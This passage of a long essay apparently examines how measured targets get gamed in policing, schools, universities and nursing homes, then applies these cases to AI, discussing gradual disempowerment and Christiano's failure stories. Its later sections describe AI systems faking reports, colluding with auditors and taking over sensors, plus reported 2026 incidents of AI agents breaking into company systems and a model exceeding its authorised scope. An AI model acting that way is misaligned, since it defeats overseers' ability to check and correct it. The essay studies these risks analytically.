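On this independent test, the law did some good. In a 2011 study, the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had similar penalties before 2002 with states that didn't, where the law made much more difference to existing policy. By 2007 the law had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Older pupils, especially weaker ones, also improved somewhat in mathematics,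 but Dee and Jacob detected no improvement in younger pupils' reading.

Scores on tests that carried penalties often rose much faster than learning did. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron had documented this in Kentucky before the federal law existed. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders there gained about 0.6 standard deviations in mathematics on the state's test but less than 0.2 on the national one. Part of such a gap can be legitimate, because a state's test may match its curriculum better. But a teacher who notices that the test always asks for the area of a rectangle and never of a triangle can raise scores without teaching much geometry. Nobody has lied or cheated, yet the state announces a gain in mathematics although the pupils have mainly improved at the kinds of question on its test.

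Schools also changed how they used classroom time. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group, 62 per cent of school districts had increased the time for reading or mathematics in primary schools since the law came in, and 44 per cent had taken time from other subjects or activities, including science, history, art and breaks. Those that made cuts removed roughly half an hour a day on average. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found a different kind of displacement in Chicago, where pupils in the middle improved but the weakest didn't. A school's rating depended on how many pupils passed, so teachers could improve it by spending an hour with a child just below the pass mark, but not with one far below. However, weaker pupils also gained in Dee and Jacob's national results, so the pattern may have varied between districts.

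Parents could see the new timetable, and many approved of it. There is a fair argument for moving the half hour to reading, since a child who can't read will not get far in history either, but no test measured what the child lost.

Cheating was less common but serious. Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for strange patterns in Chicago's answer sheets from the 1990s, such as a whole class giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions after failing easy ones. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of primary classrooms each year, and more often when the stakes rose. In Atlanta, reporters noticed improbable gains, and state investigators then counted erasures that changed wrong answers to right ones. In 2011 they reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators. These checks would not have detected the lost science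 lessons, because nobody had altered any answers.

Congress was due to revise the law in 2007 but did not replace it until December 2015. The missing history lessons probably mattered less politically than the impossible goal of 100 per cent proficiency, which left about half of the country's schools short of their yearly targets by 2011. The new law, the Every Student Succeeds Act, kept the annual tests but let states decide most of the consequences. It also required at least one measure of school quality besides the main academic results. Most states chose the share of pupils who are often absent, which is also easy to count.

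People still disagree about whether this was an improvement. Scores on the national test stopped rising in about 2013 and have since fallen, most of all among the weakest pupils. Some researchers blame the weaker penalties, and others blame smartphones or pandemic school closures. The evidence comes from this independent test, whose future became less secure in March 2025, when the US Department of Education dismissed nearly all the staff of the statistics office that runs it.

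### What students and patients approve of

Universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings when deciding promotions. Checking whether good ratings go with good teaching is hard, because students choose their courses and teachers set their own exams. Scott Carrell and James West avoided both problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) by following more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The Academy assigns students to teachers at random in its compulsory courses and gives every class in a course the same exam. The students must then take more advanced courses, again with random assignment.

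In introductory calculus, teachers whose students did unusually well in the course tended to receive higher ratings, but those students did worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced and better qualified teachers got lower marks in the first course and higher marks afterwards. Carrell and West suspected that some teachers prepare students narrowly for the exam while others give them a deeper understanding, but they had no direct record of what happened in the classroom. In 2014, Michela Braga and colleagues reported that students of higher-rated teachers at Bocconi University in Milan also tended to do worse in later courses.

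Nobody deceived the students, and they gave their honest opinions, but they did so at the end of term, before they could know how well the course had prepared them. A student in a hard class and one in an easy class could discuss their teachers honestly and both reach the wrong conclusion. They needed marks from a later course and a reason to believe that the two groups had started out alike, which more debate wouldn't have given them.

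The study is limited evidence of crowding out. The differences between teachers were small, and a military academy is an unusual setting. The study shows that ratings favoured the wrong teachers, but it doesn't prove that any teacher changed her methods to get a better rating. A university that promotes people on ratings could still end up with worse teaching by keeping the teachers whom students prefer.

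Only some universities have stopped using student ratings to judge teaching when they decide on promotion and tenure. In 2018, an arbitrator ruled that what was then Ryerson University in Toronto could not use ratings to measure how well its staff taught for these decisions. The University of Southern California stopped relying on them for such decisions the same year. Many universities still use them, partly because a better method would require colleagues to observe each other's lectures.

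Doctors have a similar problem with patients. *The Cost of Satisfaction*, by Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2012), used a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults to compare the quarter most satisfied with their doctors to the quarter least satisfied, after adjusting for age, income, health and other differences.

| Outcome among the most satisfied patients | Difference from the least satisfied |
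|---|---|
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher |
| Odds of an emergency visit | 8% lower |
| Risk of death during follow-up | 26% higher |

One reading is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. The figure for deaths is the most striking but also the least secure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 53 per cent. The link with deaths could also arise because very ill people see more of their doctors, may come to depend on them and rate them highly, and then die of their illness. When Fenton and colleagues left out people in poor health and people with three or more chronic diseases, the link became stronger. This counts against the simplest form of that explanation, but a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about how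 ill someone is. It is also hard to believe that 9 per cent more spending could by itself raise deaths by a quarter.

In 2015, Xiao Xu and colleagues re-examined data from the same survey and found that people's ratings changed considerably from one year to the next, and that the link with mortality depended on which questions the researchers used and how they analysed the answers. Cathal Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and found that patients who reported better experiences usually received safer and more effective care. A patient who says that nobody explained her medicines, for example, is giving useful information about her safety. Fenton's study is therefore a reason to be careful about rewarding satisfaction, but only weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

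A measure can be corrected fairly quickly when a profession objects to it, as a dispute about pain relief shows. From October 2012, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, tied a small part of hospital payments to patient surveys, which included questions about how well staff had controlled pain. Doctors complained that this encouraged them to prescribe opioids, at a time when overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. In 2016, about four years after the policy began, Medicare decided to stop counting those questions towards payment, although it said it knew of no study that linked them to prescribing. It is hard to tell whether the change prevented any harm.

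### Profit in nursing homes

A nursing home can earn more by employing fewer nurses, as long as its beds stay full. The incomplete-contract model predicts that care will suffer, since many residents can neither judge it nor easily move. The incentive is strong for private-equity firms, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

In a paper published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2024, Atul Gupta and colleagues studied about 1,700 American nursing homes that private-equity firms had bought. The homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead used how far patients lived from each home. Most people go to a home nearby, so a patient whose nearest home belongs to a private-equity firm is more likely to end up there for a reason unrelated to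 her health. For older people on short stays paid for by Medicare, going to such a home raised the risk of death by 11 per cent. In a 2021 version of the paper, the researchers translated a similar estimate into about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years.

After the purchase, the homes employed fewer nurses per patient and met fewer care standards, which may explain part of the effect. Cutting nurses was often lawful and appeared in the homes' accounts. The estimate depends on the assumption that distance affects patients only through the home they choose. It also applies only to patients whose choice depends on distance, and the effect may differ for those whose families would drive two hours for a better home.

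Several studies have contrary findings. Sean Huang and John Bowblis studied long-term residents in Ohio in 2019 and found no clear decline in quality under private equity. Ashvin Gandhi and colleagues found that the effect on staffing depended on competition, with private-equity owners tending to add staff where homes had many rivals and cut staff where they had few. This is consistent with profit-seeking owners responding more strongly to whatever customers can observe and act on. Robert Braun and colleagues found no worse outcomes from COVID-19 in private-equity homes in the first months of the pandemic, but in a separate study they found that long-term residents there went to hospital more often. The finding of harm to short-stay patients is plausible and rests on a careful method, but it can't be generalised to all private owners.

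The industry's published numbers were also less reliable than they looked. For years, homes of all kinds reported their own staffing to the government, which turned the reports into star ratings for families. The government later switched to payroll records, which are harder to inflate because each extra nurse costs money. Using those records, Kaiser Health News found in 2018 that about seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had previously reported. Some had presumably misunderstood the form or brought in extra workers for the week of the inspection. Families had been choosing homes using staffing figures that were too high.

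As early as September 2007, *The New York Times* reported that investors had bought nursing homes and cut their nursing staff, and Congress held hearings. In 2010 Congress required homes to reveal more about who owned them, but the government didn't issue the rule that put this fully into effect until November 2023. In 2024 the government set a minimum level of staffing. Supporters said it would save lives, while the industry said that there weren't enough nurses to hire and that homes would close. A federal judge struck the minimum down in April 2025, and that July Congress blocked its enforcement until 2034. After eighteen years of public argument, families could find out more about a home's owner but still had no federal guarantee of how many nurses it employed.

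### Why a second measure mattered

In the better corrections, somebody had a second source of information that the people under pressure didn't control.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Time to the main remedy | How complete it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crime, England and Wales | Victim survey, a whistleblower, audits | About 10 years from the start of the widening gap | Most missing crimes now recorded, with relapses |
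| Street stops, New York | Published totals, residents, a lawsuit | About 11 years from the start of the rise | Nearly complete |
| School tests, United States | National test, erasure checks, surveys of schools | Nearly 14 years from the law | Weaker penalties, same subjects tested |
| Student ratings | Marks in later courses | Still under way | A few universities |
| Pain questions, United States | Doctors' complaints | About 4 years from the first payments | Complete, though the harm was uncertain |
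| Nursing-home staffing | Newspapers, death records, payroll data | Unfinished after 18 years | Disclosure but no federal minimum |

These sources were useful partly because nobody was rewarded for their results. If chief constables received a bonus for a good result in the victim survey, they would have a reason to discourage victims from taking part, and the survey would lose much of its value. It also helped that many of the sources existed before the dispute. Britain has surveyed people about crime since the early 1980s, so researchers could trace the growing gap year by year.

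Manheim suggests several ways to keep a measure useful when people know that others will judge them by it: combining different measures, keeping some of them secret, choosing at random what to check, or deciding only afterwards which measure to use. For example, if an inspector picks fifty calls at random, the officers know that inspections happen but can't give special treatment to the calls that the inspector will pick. Secrecy is a problem in an open society, though, because people have good reason to distrust a judgement by rules they aren't allowed to see.

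A second measure can reveal only losses that can be counted. Researchers could detect unrecorded burglaries, a weak grasp of calculus and deaths because they could count crimes, marks and deaths. The record therefore favours the optimists, because the known failures are the ones that eventually appeared in some other set of figures. If nursing homes have lost forty minutes of friendly conversation a week, or children have stopped reading for pleasure because reading now means practice tests, there may be no old survey to show it. People who worked in the homes and schools might remember, and an honest public could listen to them, but it would have trouble telling a real loss from nostalgia.

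### How much the cases can tell us about stronger optimisers

Police officers and head teachers are weak optimisers compared with the systems in Christiano's story. A precinct commander who wants less recorded crime might try three or four tricks, most of which his colleagues have seen before. His conscience and the risk of losing his pension may restrain him, and some of his subordinates will object, as Patrick and Schoolcraft did. In the cases that became scandals, the commander usually lowered the police figures without changing the victim survey results. A system that searches millions of strategies might find some that improve both without making anyone safer, even if it wasn't aiming at the survey. For example, if it learned that people who hardly leave their homes are seldom robbed, it might encourage everyone to stay in, and both measures would accurately show less robbery.

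Clarke argued that people who tamper with measures tend to get caught because outsiders can understand most human institutions, and gave CompStat as an example. He expected machine-learning systems to be harder to catch. Rohin Shah objected that researchers can inspect such a system more closely than they can inspect a person, so replacing individual workers needn't make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can ask the editor. Clarke conceded that the story seemed closer to replacing individuals than whole institutions, but he thought competition might then push firms towards arrangements that are harder for outsiders to follow. The cases give some support to both sides. Schoolcraft's recordings worked because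 his superiors gave their instructions in plain English, but in Chicago and Atlanta investigators found the cheating from patterns on paper before anyone confessed.

Another difference is that most of the corrections took about a decade or longer, which is more time than Christiano expected people to have. A police force that has misrecorded crime for ten years can still start recording it properly, because the officers, courts and victims are still there.

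The same technology could also shorten the delay. HMICFRS inspects each force only once every three to five years and checks a sample of incidents, because people have to do the reading. Software could compare every emergency call with the crime record the same night and send doubtful cases to a person. That would have found many of the 800,000 unrecorded crimes within weeks, because the call logs already contained the evidence. But a similar check of school timetables would not have exposed the loss of history lessons, because every school had recorded its timetable correctly.

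## Why might people who see the problem still fail to stop it?

New Yorkers knew about the street stops for years before a court restricted them, and parents could see that science and history lessons had shrunk. Clarke described five obstacles that might keep people from acting on such knowledge once AI systems run much of society. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity would delay a repair, while dependence on AI systems and opposition from them could make the damage permanent.

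### Which obstacles honesty removes

Short-term incentives can keep people from acting even when they fully understand the harm. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that software for reducing reported crime has perverse effects. If she stops using it, reported crime in her area rises and her career suffers, while the chiefs who keep it look good. Honest debate can show the chiefs that they would all like to change, but the first to do so would still be penalised.

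Some regulatory capture would also continue, since much of it is lawful and public. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when it faced new regulation. In an honest debate, voters would at least know about such spending and could punish the politicians who gave in to it.

Clarke expected AI to increase ambiguity by spreading misinformation, which could split people's attention even if it convinced nobody. Honest debate would prevent that. But defenders of the current arrangements could still cite good figures, because the AI systems would be improving those figures. A critic might have only a vague sense that life could be better.

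Honest debate would not make people less dependent on AI. Clarke asks what people would do if research found that electricity would make the distant future worse. He expects they would study changes to the grid and try to discredit the research, but wouldn't switch the power off. With AI, people could also lose the skills they would need to replace it. A country that closed its medical schools and regretted it fifteen years later would need about ten more years to train new doctors, and might struggle to find anyone to teach them.

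Assuming honest debate rules out only some of the ways AI systems might oppose people who try to stop them. A police system built only to minimise today's complaints might give better protection to people who don't complain. That penalises people for speaking, so the assumption rules it out. But a more general system might, without lying, use force or cut funding for research on AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Clarke's post, expected competition to favour these general systems because long-term planning greatly helps anyone seeking money or power.

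Rohin Shah thought dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. If he is right, honest debate would do little once they had set in. He also thought people could prevent the failure while AI was replacing individual workers, but probably not once it replaced whole institutions. In the earlier period, incentives, capture and ambiguity would largely determine whether people acted, and honest debate could weaken at least the last two.

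### Climate, farming and the colonisation of New Zealand

Clarke looked for the same obstacles in history. Electricity companies kept burning fossil fuels because any company that stopped alone would lose business. Five large oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union in roughly the decade before he wrote. Scientists didn't reach a consensus on the human contribution to climate change until the 1990s. Oil companies also paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science, so climate change isn't a clean test of honest debate. However, yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, although most governments have accepted the science for much of that time. Some countries, including Britain, have cut their own emissions by about half. Much of the recent progress came after solar and wind power became cheap, which lowered the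 cost of acting on what people already knew.

Clarke's second case is the spread of farming, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, though researchers still dispute some of the evidence from skeletons. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers could drive out neighbouring hunter-gatherers. After a few generations, a farming community had too many people to live by hunting and had probably forgotten many of the skills. This is good evidence that a way of life can spread by making groups stronger without making their members better off. It is weaker evidence about informed people, because nobody at the time could have compared farmers' health with their distant ancestors' health.

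Māori were the only inhabitants of New Zealand in 1769, but by 1872 the British had a large influence over its future. Trade at first made Māori richer, and it also brought guns. Tribes without guns suffered terrible defeats, so each tribe had a strong reason to trade, even though selling land weakened Māori as a whole. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control.

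Shah thought this was quite close to how he would expect an AI failure to happen. But deception played a large part. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, which gave the British a right to govern, while the English version gave them full sovereignty. With an accurate translation, many chiefs might have refused. A tribe would still have needed guns if its neighbours had them, so honesty could have prevented some of the loss of land without ending the arms race. The British also arrived with goals of their own, which makes them more like the influence-seeking AI in Christiano's Part II.

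Clarke chose cases in which the obstacles prevented a repair, and he suggested that others look for cases in which they didn't. The treaty to protect the ozone layer is one. Chemical companies competed and lobbied over that too, but only a few made the harmful gases, and they could develop substitutes. So competition and lobbying don't always prevent a repair, particularly if it's cheap.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

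We can't tell from these cases what the people involved would have chosen if they could have acted together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this for social media in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025).

The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Some students would later get a randomly drawn offer, but only if their answers showed that they would accept it, so a student who asked for more than she needed risked missing an offer she would have liked. The researchers then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants to leave together.

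| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required if the others had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

If we take the averages at face value, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on campus used the app. If only she left, she would lose another $55, for a total of $79. So she stays, although she would pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report that the average amount students would pay for this rises to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram when non-users are included. Among users who wished the platform were gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

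This trap works even if nobody is mistaken. A student whose friends arrange their evenings on Instagram may correctly expect to miss some of those evenings if she leaves. A platform can also attract users by making things worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who has the other kind of phone. A company that measures its success by its number of users has a reason to add such features even if they don't improve the product for existing users.

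The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have disliked the platforms more than other students did. The researchers would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Answers also varied with the question. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for a joint break, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 57 per cent preferred a world without it. A general dislike of technology can't explain the results, since only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

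The experiment shows that informed people can be stuck, but not that they must stay stuck. A legislature can make a rule that binds everyone, which the students couldn't do. Australia has required platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts since December 2025. Honest debate could help by revealing how many people would support such a rule. But a ban on one platform may only move the problem to others. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more when a proposed ban would remove everyone from TikTok at once than when a single user left.

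### When institutions no longer need people

People who see the problem can stop it through legislation only if the legislature still responds to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. If AI takes over that work, people could lose their influence without any AI system planning to take it.

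People earn money by working and spend it on things they want. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and roughly 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If firms replace workers with AI, people who own little besides their ability to work will have less to spend and won't be able to threaten to strike. Firms will then have less reason to serve them. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Accurate wage figures could therefore reassure people until shortly before the collapse.

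States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes only AI companies has less to lose if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy, and automated police won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have nobody to spread it. AI systems could spread such an ideology without human followers. Much of the cultural danger Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from propaganda and addictive content, which honest debate would exclude. But people who avoided AI might still be left out of conversations, as a student without Instagram might be.

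People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another. For instance, a state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use early, before governments lose the incentive to help. In support, it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better evidence that a state with oil can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which supports the advice to set the rules early.

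The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to this worry by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, but that power may give them less control than it appears to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, and considers disempowerment permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. An election changes a government partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a leader who ignored the result. AI systems in those jobs could also refuse if their designers made them obey the constitution, but somebody would have to insist on that design before the systems were in place.

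Another criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A shortage of chips or a public revolt could interrupt progress and give people time to respond. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A patient, for example, can decide whether to have an operation without controlling how the surgeon performs it.

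### Whether honest advisers would be enough

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also argue that people with capable, truthful AI advisers could protect their own interests, a reply that fits the assumption of honest debate especially well. A minister or shareholder could ask whether a proposed arrangement would leave her without power in twenty years. If it would, she could refuse out of self-interest, without needing an agreement with her rivals. On this view, people lose control only if the AI systems are misaligned, or if a few people use them to take power from everybody else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that people may be able to deal with problems as they emerge.

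Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual AI systems is enough, because each system can do what its user asks while institutions drift away from what people want. Defenders of their argument imagine two rival groups, each with its own AI. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. If that condition slows the second group down, the first wins, even if honest advisers warned both groups that this would happen.

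The result depends on what it means to stay in charge. If people have to approve every decision, they will slow their group down. The first group could instead let its AI make all the decisions and use what it wins for the group's benefit, as a fund manager invests for clients who never choose a share. That might put the group at almost no disadvantage. But people would need to know that the AI is serving them, and careful checks may take longer than a rival is willing to wait. So even if somebody has solved alignment in principle, competition can reward a group that skips those checks.

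AI advisers could also gain control by being useful. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops questioning it. A developer might show before release that no single answer could do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user's trust grows. A client whose adviser has been right about ninety-nine investments may approve the hundredth without reading the reasons, even if the adviser has honestly listed its doubts. Competition could also encourage clients to stop checking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI, so a client who still reads the reasons may first lose to one who doesn't.

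Good advice also doesn't solve the police chief's problem. An AI adviser could tell her that the software is harmful, that every other chief knows it, and that she will lose her job if she acts alone. It might help the chiefs draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it, which would help a great deal. But it would need permission, and a government that runs its own advisers may forbid them to help with reforms that threaten the government.

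### A society that debates and still loses

Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), describes a society that monitors, regulates and argues about its AI but loses control anyway. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He considered each of these fairly unlikely.

At first, people can fix what goes wrong. An AI adviser puts its clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can fake the reports coming out of it. People respond by penalising results that later turn out to be false, and they add more auditors, cameras and satellites. When criminals become able to kidnap people with drones, new rules make it possible to hold somebody responsible. These repairs work,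 but people understand the resulting system less and less.

For a while, people still know enough to shut it all down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. People are also healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, so it isn't clear what harm a shutdown would spare them.

At first, watchdogs explain real dangers and the public acts on them. Later, AI auditors that developers have trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand, while other auditors always report that everything is fine. People can't tell real warnings from baseless ones, so they stop listening to either. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and make the reports look perfect forever.

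That ending depends on faked data, but honest debate would stop helping well before then, because nobody could check the claims that mattered. The story is less convincing about why nobody finds a way to check the warnings. Christiano says a huge amount of alignment work would be going on, with help from powerful AI, but he leaves it out of the story because he thinks it might not succeed.

He set the story over about three years but guessed that such a transition could take anywhere from three to thirty. He thought a slower one would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. That raises the question of whether people who want more time can get it.

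### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training.

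In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. On 5 October, people from AI companies and others who had recently left them spoke at a New York City Council hearing, which KSAT covered in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

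These events are good evidence for the view that an open society will correct itself. The pauses began within weeks of the break-in, and a direct competitor accepted Amodei's first proposal almost immediately. By 25 September OpenAI had also announced a broader pause on its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company then gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026).

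Competition continued anyway. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, though it restricted the most dangerous functions. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared.

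The US government offered little help with coordination at home. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reported that the president rejected new limits in mid-September. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

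By 7 October, companies had taken several steps on their own but had no binding agreement on pace. Clarke's first obstacle would produce this pattern, but some of those involved didn't want a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had delayed one of his own models but implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He and the president disagreed about whether to slow down, unlike students who wished they could all leave Instagram together.

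It is also hard to know how much the others would give up. The students' answers could cost them money, whereas an executive can call for coordination without expecting it to happen. A leading company might even benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Withholding a finished model is better evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a product that exceeded its instructions. Conditional offers would reveal more. If each company published the limits it would accept if its main rivals did too, and let outsiders check that it complied, the public could see whether the companies were in a trap or simply disagreed.

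## Could well-informed people say what was being lost?

AI companies can put an offer to slow down in writing because everyone involved knows roughly what a training run is. Many of the goods in Christiano's story are harder to describe. In the city whose scheduling system made home visits punctual but short, a client might tell the council that her carer "isn't really there any more". The council might ask what she means, since the carer arrives on time and does every task on the list, and the published figures are improving. If she can't explain, the council will have little to act on, even if the debate is honest and she gets a hearing.

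People may be unable to explain a loss for quite different reasons, and some of these are much easier to overcome than others.

### Skills and experiences without words

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. A carer who has visited the same man for three years may notice from the way he opens the door that he has stopped eating. If a planner asks her what the long visits achieve, she will probably mention meals and medicines, because those are on her form. Once the system sends a different carer each day, nobody notices how he opens the door or can report that such noticing has stopped.

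Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no laboratory had succeeded from written instructions alone, and that all the successful teams had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

But even if nobody has put a piece of knowledge into words, it may still be possible to do so. Polanyi himself pointed out that the police can help a witness describe a face by offering a collection of noses, eyes and mouths to choose from. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed experienced nurses who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before tests confirmed it. The nurses tended to put this down to intuition, but when they went through particular cases in detail, they produced a list of warning signs, including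 some that the medical literature of the time didn't mention. Detailed questioning can therefore recover a good deal of this knowledge, as long as somebody asks while the nurses still do the work.

A person can sometimes describe everything that happened to her but lack the concept she needs to make a complaint about it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice when it happens because a group has had too little say in forming the ideas people use to understand their society. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in 1974 after a professor's repeated advances had made her ill. When she claimed unemployment benefit and had to say why she had left, she gave personal reasons, and the state rejected her claim. In 1975 a group of women at Cornell discovered that they had all had similar experiences.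 They wanted to hold a public meeting about these experiences and tried several names for them before settling on "sexual harassment". The US Supreme Court recognised sexual harassment as a form of illegal discrimination in 1986.

The philosopher Rebecca Mason objects that women like Wood already understood that someone had wronged them, but lacked an audience that shared the idea. If Mason is right, honest debate should help a lot, because victims can teach everyone else what they know. It would help less if the victims lacked the idea too. The women at Cornell found a name quickly because they met and compared experiences, whereas the city's clients each sit at home alone. The scheduling system might also cause a new kind of loss, which no group would have a word for.

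### Losses that stop feeling like losses

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Most of a stock could disappear over several careers without any scientist seeing more than a modest fall. Pauly recommended using old anecdotes to correct for this, such as a colleague's grandfather complaining in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

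Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest did. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although they could have asked older men in the same villages.

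Market signals may not reveal such a loss either. Loren McClenachan studied photographs of tourists in Key West, Florida, with the fish they had caught. Between the 1950s and 2007, the average weight of the fish fell from about 20 kilograms to 2.3. The price of a fishing trip did not fall to match, and the tourists in the later pictures look just as pleased. A company that judged its trips by sales or customer satisfaction would have seen no sign of the loss.

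People can stop talking about a loss while it still makes them feel worse. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues studied more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People commented on unusual temperatures, but what counted as unusual depended on the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years. After several abnormal years they stopped remarking on the weather, yet it still worsened the tone of their posts as much as before.

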